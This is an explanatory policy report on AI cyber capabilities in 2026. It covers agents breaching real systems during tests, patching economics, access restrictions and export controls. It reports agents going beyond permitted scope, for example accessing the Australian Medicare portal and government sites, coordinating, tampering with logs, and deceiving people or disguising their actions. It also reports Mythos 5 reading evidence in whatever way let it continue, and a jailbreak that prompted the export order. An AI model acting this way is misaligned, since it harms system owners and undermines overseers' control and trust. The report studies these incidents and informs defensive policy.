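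On 1 October it resumed most of its testing and published an account of its recent security changes and, in AISI's words, "the work that remains". Its August commitments had included two slower jobs, an audit of past evaluations for similar behaviour and an independent review by METR. Blocking internet access completely, as AISI did for Zero Energy, makes tests safer but less realistic, since real attackers can look things up online.

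The NCSC has given similar advice to other organisations that run agents. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC recommends denying network access by default, monitoring agents in real time and always being able to "pull the plug". It also warns against relying on instructions alone.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, another agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test that was not a hacking exercise. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. It then accessed the portal of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, where it read internal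 files and created a small test file. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* says the non-public material it viewed included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the US. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of old agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address for tips from the public about security flaws. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it. A legal duty to report could have shortened only the 29 days, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

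The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. Services Australia's security staff first saw the email about a day and a half after it arrived. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. OpenAI wanted to control when the public found out, and so did a senior official at Services Australia, who planned to ask the company not to announce anything without the agency's agreement.

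#### Which duties to report existed?

Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI-related cyber incidents, though the government was considering one. Its privacy law requires organisations to assess and report certain breaches of personal information, but it probably did not apply because the agent apparently saw no personal information. The law also places these duties on the organisation that holds the data, and Services Australia did not know about the breach. Even when a duty is clear, organisations may be slow to act on it. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit finding that Services Australia processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025.

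Australian law also prohibits computer intrusion, and a government taskforce is considering whether the breach was a crime. Such laws can be used to punish a break-in, but they do not specify whom a foreign company must inform or how soon. After the wiki case, OpenAI complained that the industry had no "clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

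#### The parliamentary hearing

On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said OpenAI delayed giving notice because it wanted to establish the facts first, and accepted that it should have done so with only partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This is probably the most important admission from the hearing, because it means the agency's safety depended on OpenAI's honesty.

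Kwon also said OpenAI had written to a technical inbox because its staff treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Researchers normally report software flaws this way, but a foreign company's agent breaking into a government system is also a diplomatic and possibly a criminal matter. The email took days to reach the people responsible for those matters.

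By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing tests back to November 2025 and spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records. Kwon said that new real-time monitoring had let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. If warnings that fast become normal, they will be a great improvement on 83 days. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome mandatory reporting. The hearing did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law.

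British ministers intend to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Turner mentions another idea from the NCSC that would help across borders. Organisations could label their agents' internet traffic so that recipients can find out whose agent it is. A victim that noticed the agent could then contact the company without waiting for an email.

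### Poor containment or reckless models?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they appeared to believe it. This description is largely right. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. OpenAI likewise concluded that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

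But poor containment explains only how the agents could reach real systems. OpenAI's agents got past the isolation themselves in July. AISI's agents had internet access by design, and one used it to deceive people. The Medicare agent was looking for statistics and had no instructions to hack anything.

Anthropic has since changed its mind, largely because of experiments on the transcripts. It restarted Mythos 5 from points during the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the attack to separate copies of the model, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue,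 and was willing to risk harm to finish the task.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident. The internal research model originally stopped after identifying the systems as real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do to a real target.

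AISI's simulated test, published on 28 September, has the same limitation. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off, carried out a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those percentages would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, and if those were the counts, two models with the same underlying rate would differ this much less than 1% of the time. In OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, however, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The results could both be right, since a model can behave better on average but worse in one kind of situation. Astra is also better at hacking, so it may succeed in attacks where Sol would try and fail.

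The evidence therefore supports the claim that models pursue goals beyond their permitted scope, if "goals" means the tasks people gave them. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the models had other aims, worked together or tried to avoid oversight. Of these three findings, only the lack of other aims seems to hold beyond Anthropic's incidents, because OpenAI's agents coordinated and tried to tamper with logs, and AISI's agent disguised what it had done.

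It is less clear how often this would happen outside tests. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything. The Medicare case is a reason to doubt this, although it involved another company's model, which lacked the usual safeguards.

No one has established why the models behave this way. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and acknowledges that the investigation could take weeks or months.

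## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

The skill that let test agents break into Hugging Face also helps people who maintain software. A model that can find a flaw in a program can find it for the program's maker, who can repair it before anyone attacks. Which side gains more from AI depends heavily on how fast defenders repair the flaws they find, and in 2026 they were finding flaws much faster than they could repair them.

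### The offence-defence balance

Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. A common measure is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people also use the term for other things, such as the damage attacks do or the incentive to launch them. These can move in different directions, since AI could make break-ins more common but each one less harmful. The paper concludes that deciding which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. To do that, a government still needs to know what is holding defenders back.

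Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. AI has much the same effect as extra investment, because it lets attackers and defenders find more flaws for the same money. In their model of the search for zero-days, a flaw counts as one if the attacker finds it and the defender does not. The "defender" here means everyone with an interest in fixing the software. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The expected number of zero-days, S, is then

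S = A × (1 − D/N)

There is a D/N chance that the defender has also found any given flaw the attacker finds, which would make it useless for the attack. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker can again expect only 9, and if each finds all 100, none. If both sides put in equal effort, further investment therefore favours the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and the defender after that.

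Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps in its line where an attacker can concentrate forces, while a large one can cover the whole front. The pattern holds only if the defender can eventually cover everything. They doubt that a warship can do this against missiles, because its interceptors sometimes miss and it can't fill the sky with them. In that case, more missiles on both sides would keep favouring the attacker.

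### Where the argument may fail

In the model, nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, programmers add flaws all the time, and AI now helps them write more code. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. AI could also help by catching mistakes before a program's release.

The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. Similar AI tools may find similar flaws, which would favour the defender. In the extreme case, both sides use a tool that finds the same flaws in the same order, and an attacker who makes no more effort than the defender gets no zero-days. There is a little evidence of overlap. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched when Anthropic reported them. But Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that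 attackers rarely know about the flaws defenders find, so finding more of them does little to stop attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the best later study gave him inconclusive support, but that study predates current AI tools.

The most doubtful assumption is that a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. In reality someone must write a patch and users must install it. Suppose defenders repair only a share c of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The formula becomes

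S = A × (1 − cD/N)

With equal effort, better search now starts to benefit the defender only when each side has found N/(2c) flaws. If c is less than one half, that number is larger than N, so better search tools help attackers at every level of investment. For example, with 100 flaws and a repair share of 40%, the attacker can expect 40 usable flaws when each side finds 50, and 60 when each side finds all of them. This extension is as crude as the original model, but it shows why the number of flaws discovered is a poor measure of defensive progress.

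Finally, defenders may not invest at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies spend money on defence. If only attackers invest, they gain the advantage.

### What each side has in its favour

An attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its maker finds and fixes 990 of them. An attacker with a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining ten has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one.

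Attackers can also tolerate failure. If a model reports a flaw that doesn't exist or writes an exploit that doesn't work, the attacker loses some computing time and tries again. A defender who installs a faulty patch may take down a hospital's records system, so someone has to check the model's work first. Attackers can therefore use an unreliable model sooner than defenders can.

Defenders own the system, so they have its design documents and logs, and usually code that outsiders can't read. They can test it without trying to avoid alarms, and they can look for flaws in a program before releasing it, when there is nothing yet to attack. One repair can also protect everyone who uses the software. When a cloud company fixes a flaw in its own service, it protects all its customers from that flaw at once, while an attacker who finds a flaw still has to attack each victim.

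An attacker can rarely complete an intrusion with a single flaw. They have to get through several more stages, and the defender may notice any of them. If an intrusion took 32 steps and the defender had just a 2% chance of noticing each one, the chance of noticing at least one would be about 48%. That assumes someone is watching, which many organisations can't afford around the clock. Irregular found almost no improvement in evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which is encouraging for organisations that can afford it.

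It is hard to give defenders AI tools without also helping attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for detecting software flaws may help malicious actors find and exploit them, and it treats how to tip the balance towards defence as an open question. Timing also matters, because whoever gets a tool first has a temporary advantage.

### The patching race

When a maker releases a patch, attackers can study what it changed and write an exploit for systems that don't have it yet. A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows how much depends on speed. Suppose the share of systems still unpatched t days after the patch is exp(−t/τ), where τ is the average number of days users take to install it. If an exploit appears on day e, the average exposure per system, in days, is

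exposure = τ × exp(−e/τ)

The exposure is the area under the curve of unpatched systems from day e onwards. If the exploit appears before the patch, every system is exposed until the patch comes out, so the exposure is that waiting time plus τ.

| Average time to install the patch (τ) | When the exploit appears | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days after the patch | about 11 days |
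| 30 days | 1 day after the patch | about 29 days |
| 12 days | 1 day after the patch | about 11 days |
| 12 days | 14 days before the patch | 26 days |

If AI cuts the time needed to write an exploit from 30 days to one, exposure rises from 11 days to 29. To undo this, users would have to install patches in 12 days on average, two and a half times as fast as before. In the last row, the attacker finds the flaw two weeks before a patch exists. Users can't reduce their exposure below 14 days by installing patches faster, so the software maker has to write the patch sooner or users have to protect the system in another way.

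Real patching is slower and less regular. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covered flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as those that let staff connect from home. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and the median fix took 32 days. In the model, a median of 32 days implies a τ of about 46 days, and hardly any system would still be unpatched after a year. The many flaws left unfixed in Verizon's data show that some owners take far longer than the model predicts, or never patch.

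Attackers often exploit flaws soon after they are disclosed. The security company VulnCheck counted 159 flaws first reported as exploited in early 2025, and attackers had used 28.3% of them within a day of disclosure. This sample leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, so it doesn't mean that users have only a day to install every patch. It also predates the strongest AI models. In *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance published in June, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is further reducing the time between discovery and exploitation, but gives no figure.

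### What defenders have found with AI

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final results, announced in August 2025, the teams' systems had found 54 flaws that the organisers planted in open-source software and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for them. The average cost was about $152 per task. The 80% repair rate for planted flaws would be well above the extended model's turning point of 50%. But a patch that passes the competition's checks still has to reach users, and software maintainers may reject it.

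Google's Big Sleep agent looks for flaws in real software. In October 2024 it found one in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release, so no user was at risk. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, known until then only to attackers, in time to stop them from using it. Outsiders can confirm the flaw more easily than the attackers' plans. By August 2025 Google had listed 20 flaws that the agent had found in open-source software.

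Anthropic's programme is much larger. In April 2026 the company gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result is especially useful because it counts repairs as well as discoveries. There is no similar total of repairs for all the partners.

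Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security companies, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 14%. This was an early count, and the usual deadline for publishing a flaw is 90 days after discovery, so more patches were certain to follow.

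By September, Anthropic's total had grown to 26,153 findings. Garrity checked the company's public ledger and found that Anthropic had reported fewer than 10% of them to maintainers, who had fixed 202. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. On either count, maintainers had fixed less than 2% of the total. That comparison is a little harsh, because the total includes minor flaws and false alarms. But even among the flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn, maintainers had fixed only about 9%, according to the ledger.

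The British government got better results, on a smaller scale, when it searched its own code. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre in June 2026, describes a month-long pilot in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to scan public code. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. That excludes staff time, which probably cost more. The critical weaknesses could have exposed data or let an outsider run code on government systems. Departments have fixed them all and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

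The teams built their own tools. One team passed each set of code through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's work, and a person then checked every line of the result. Another ran ordinary scanning software, then asked the models to investigate the results and look for ways to combine several small weaknesses into an attack. The Coordination Centre concluded that this design work mattered more than the choice of model. It plans to extend the pilot to more departments and to unpublished government code. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar two-week exercise, in which the institute searched its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes.

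Attackers have also begun to use AI to search for new flaws. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reported in June that Google had disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI. Public evidence still suggests that defenders have found far more flaws with AI than attackers have, although attackers have good reason to keep theirs secret.

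### Why repairs lag behind

Anthropic thinks progress used to be limited by how fast flaws could be found, and is now limited by how fast they can be checked, reported and repaired. For each serious finding, a reviewer reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down.

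Weak reports also take up maintainers' scarce time. Garrity gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a tool for transferring data. Of the five flaws Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to judge the model by, and other projects have had better results with it. But maintainers also get a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people, so they can't assume a new report is worth reading.

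Garrity questions Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its checked findings are real, because the ledger has more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weak evidence against the claim, since withdrawing a mistaken report takes less time than fixing a flaw, and the 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings make up only 9% of the ledger. His criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Among findings with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Exaggerated ratings make it harder for maintainers to know what to fix first.

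Organisations fix code faster when they own it. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than in open-source projects largely because the companies were fixing their own software. The British pilot had the same advantage. Better automatic repair should help, but the Coordination Centre warns that AI-written patches must not overwhelm their reviewers.

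Even a successful repair effort creates work for users. Anthropic cites a release by the security company Palo Alto Networks that contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Every organisation that uses such products has to test and install every patch. Without more staff, it will take longer on average to patch, and some of the benefit of the repairs will be lost.

New Zealand's NCSC recommends fixing the causes behind whole classes of flaws as well as individual flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, this reduces N, the total number of flaws, which helps even if nobody has found most of them yet. Fixing causes is slower at first because it usually means rewriting parts of a program.

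Defenders may not have long to fix software flaws before attackers can find them with AI too. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced models by four to seven months on its cyber tests. Five months after Glasswing began, Anthropic had not yet reported nine-tenths of the flaws it had found in open-source software. Anyone who finds the same flaws with a similar model could exploit them before they are reported and fixed.

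### Old systems and small organisations

A company that writes its own software can use AI to find flaws in it and then fix them. A small business or local clinic mostly runs other people's software, so it has to wait for suppliers to issue patches and then install them, and it may have no one assigned to do this. Old systems are harder to protect because the manufacturer may have stopped issuing patches or gone out of business. AI can help an attacker find a flaw in such a system, but a defender who finds the same flaw may be unable to fix it.

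In the patching model, these slow cases can account for most of the exposure. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of systems take an average of 5 days to patch and the other 10% take 200. If an exploit appears after one day, the average exposure is about 24 days, and the slow 10% account for about 84% of it. Halving the fast group's patching time would reduce average exposure by about 2 days, while halving the slow group's would reduce it by about 10. New tools mostly help the fast group, whose owners already have security staff who can use them.

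Small organisations do benefit when someone else maintains their software. A clinic that uses a cloud service gets the provider's fixes automatically, and a browser that updates itself protects its users even if they haven't heard of the flaw. Some of the best ways to help small organisations are therefore to move them to services that others maintain and make suppliers responsible for updates. Anthropic advises software makers to be more persistent with customers who still run versions with known flaws. That may help owners who have forgotten to update, but it can't help those whose equipment no longer receives updates.

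### The planned Cyber Shield

The British government also wants to use AI to defend networks during an attack. Futurescot reports that the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology are developing a national "Cyber Shield". Its "red" agents would look for weaknesses, and its "blue" agents would detect and contain intrusions, share what they learn and fix problems automatically.

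The NCSC lists six capabilities that the shield would need. Two extend fairly ordinary work, scanning British networks and web domains to see what is exposed and blocking harmful domains across the country. A third is sharing information between organisations fast enough to coordinate a response. The other three depend more on advances in AI: automated discovery and repair on critical networks, agents that cooperate nationally but stay under the control of individual organisations, and AI that owners can trust to make safe changes to live systems. The NCSC acknowledges that some of the six need further research.

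Trust will probably be the hardest of these to achieve. An agent that wrongly cuts off a hospital's network does the same damage as an attacker who takes it offline. Agents in tests have also gone beyond their permitted scope, and a defensive agent would need broad powers to be useful. Operators could let agents act alone on steps that are easy to reverse, such as blocking a web address, and require human approval for the rest. However, waiting for approval slows the response, and the purpose of using agents is to keep up with fast attacks.

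### Optimists, sceptics and the NCSC

Paul Chichester of the NCSC told Expert Insights that one of the "real positives" of frontier models is that defenders are using them to find flaws before adversaries do. He said defenders in government are finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. Anthropic expects that important code will eventually be far more secure and hacking far less common, but it considers the present period dangerous because people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. The British pilot and Mozilla's repairs show that using AI for defence can work when the people who find the flaws can also fix them.

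The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic had not released enough detail for anyone to check its data. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The Coordination Centre's experience partly supports him, since it found that many models perform about equally well with good tools around them. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests that the model matters, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. If Schneier is right, attackers can already find many of these flaws with models that anyone can buy, and slow patching is more dangerous than Anthropic suggests.

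The NCSC as an institution is more worried than Chichester's remarks might suggest. Futurescot reports its warning that frontier AI could shift the balance in favour of attackers. The two positions are compatible, because a well-run government department can gain from AI while a neglected network becomes easier to attack. After AISI published the Zero Energy results in December 2026, the NCSC's Peter Haigh set out what organisations should do. Infosecurity Magazine lists his advice:

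- Disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need to be there, and put the others behind identity checks or a private connection.
- Know which systems are connected and who is responsible for each.
- Find and deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.
- Monitor continuously and respond quickly to suspicious activity.
- Be able to isolate and restore a compromised system while essential services keep running.
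- Take old systems offline if staff can't scan, patch or monitor them properly.
- Use passkeys (a replacement for passwords that resists phishing), protect administrators' accounts, test backups and practise for an incident.

Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new, but said it has become more urgent. In the patching model, dealing with flaws within hours would greatly reduce exposure. If organisations took half a day on average and an exploit appeared after one day, the average exposure would be under two hours. Most organisations cannot test a patch that fast, so they would sometimes have to choose between the risk of an untested patch and the risk of an attack. If an organisation can do without the affected service for a few hours, switching it off may be safer than either.

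Much of the advice does not depend on patches, so it helps against flaws that no defender has found. A system that cannot be reached from the internet is harder to attack whether or not it has a flaw. New Zealand's agency similarly tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in. The hardest instruction to follow is to take old systems offline, because a factory or hospital may have no replacement for the machine that an old system controls. The factory or hospital can at least disconnect the machine from the internet and the rest of the network, but staff then have to carry data to and from it by hand.

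## Who decides whether a model with strong attack skills is released, and to whom?

In the United States, the company that builds a model normally decides when to release it and who can use it, following a safety policy it wrote itself. The large developers have voluntarily agreed to let the government test models before release. In June 2026 the government overruled Anthropic, using export controls to bar foreigners from two of its models. The European Union can order a dangerous model off its market. Britain has no such power, and it can't require developers to submit models for testing.

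### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for hacking skill. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is "Critical" if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

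A model rated High needs safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage if somebody stole it or it acted outside its instructions. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide, and a board committee oversees them.

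OpenAI's two levels describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework instead uses uplift, meaning how much a model helps attackers, and sets its cyber threshold at the point where that help is enough to add severe harm. Uplift is closer to what the public cares about, but to measure it, testers have to compare attackers who have the model with attackers who don't. OpenAI's levels are easier to test, though words such as "hardened" leave a lot to the company's judgement.

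OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition but could not rule this out, so it applied the rules as a precaution. It began sending suspicious requests to an older model and introduced identity checks for security professionals who needed fuller access. Seven months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical but still released the model with cyber safeguards. It reserved less restricted features for customers it had vetted.

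Government tests seem to have mostly confirmed the Critical rating rather than decided it. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and OpenAI may have taken those results into account. But OpenAI announced the rating on its own authority in September, and AISI didn't publish its Zero Energy results until December. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI thinks these results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

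Zero Energy fits the second definition of Critical fairly well, because the models had one objective and no hints, and built some of their own tools. It is less clear that the network was "hardened", because it had no defenders and some protections were disabled. A stricter reader could have rated GPT-6 Astra as High rather than Critical. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but no outsider could have overruled it if it hadn't. The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

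### Defenders first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without putting it on general sale. It gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

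In June, Anthropic similarly restricted Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, a related model with strong safeguards, to everyone, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

OpenAI has relied more on vetting than on invitations. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their security staff. This can reach many more defenders than a list of partners, but it also gives access to people about whom OpenAI knows little beyond their identity. Verifying people's identity does not establish that they have good intentions, although it gives police a starting point for investigating misuse.

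The argument for restricting access is that defenders need time to write and install patches, while attackers could use a model as soon as it was released to everyone. The patching model gives a rough estimate of how much a head start helps. With a median fix time of 32 days, about 52% of systems would still be unpatched after 30 days, but only about 7% after four months. This assumes every patch comes out on the first day, so the real benefit is smaller. A head start also doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has reported to the software's maker.

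One objection is that a private company ends up choosing who gets protection. The Glasswing launch partners Anthropic named were all based in the United States, and some sell security products, so early access also gave them a commercial advantage. People elsewhere still benefit to some extent, because when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, users in Poland and Indonesia receive the same patch as users in Texas. But Glasswing partners will not search the code that a Polish ministry wrote for itself. The ministry would need its own access, as British departments had when they searched their public code.

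The White House's executive order of 2 June calls for a voluntary framework in which developers can work with the American government to select the trusted partners who receive a covered model early. This partly answers the complaint that companies choose alone, but a foreign organisation may now need approval from both the developer and the government. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, smaller AI companies were unhappy that the government kept this framework confidential. The secrecy makes it harder for developers who haven't seen the rules to plan their releases.

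### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, a few days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to separate Americans from everyone else, so it switched both models off for all its customers. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

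Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the letter gave a national security reason. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause appears to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the problem and that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously.

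Accounts of this jailbreak differ widely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites public reports that it unlocked Fable 5's unrestricted cyber skills, such as finding zero-days and writing exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and the demonstration turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

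A request to fix flaws can be harmful, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Anthropic's stronger point is that if attackers could get the same help from other models, withdrawing Fable 5 would barely hinder them but would deprive defenders of a lot of help. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell which account was more accurate.

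Anthropic also warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. OpenAI also wants a larger federal role. In June, it argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the government has classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise that no company can replicate.

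### Was the order legal?

The letter relied on other laws, so it did not formally contradict the promise in the 2 June executive order not to create a licensing requirement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that this promise does not address export controls, and called a model with advanced cyber skills "a strong candidate" for them.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Sending one is much faster than writing a rule for a whole industry. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

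The department had not used these powers in this way before, and Mayer Brown raises three difficulties:

- Earlier controls had covered a model's parameters or source code. This one seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology.
- Most customers never receive a copy of a model. They send it requests over the internet. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export.
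- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world.

The second difficulty looks the most serious. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. But Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists, so the bill isn't proof that the department lacked it.

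On the third point, the department could argue that a spy can pose as a customer in Canada or Germany, so a ban covering only China and Russia would be easy to evade. That would justify checking foreign customers carefully, but it is a weaker reason for cutting off an allied government's security agency.

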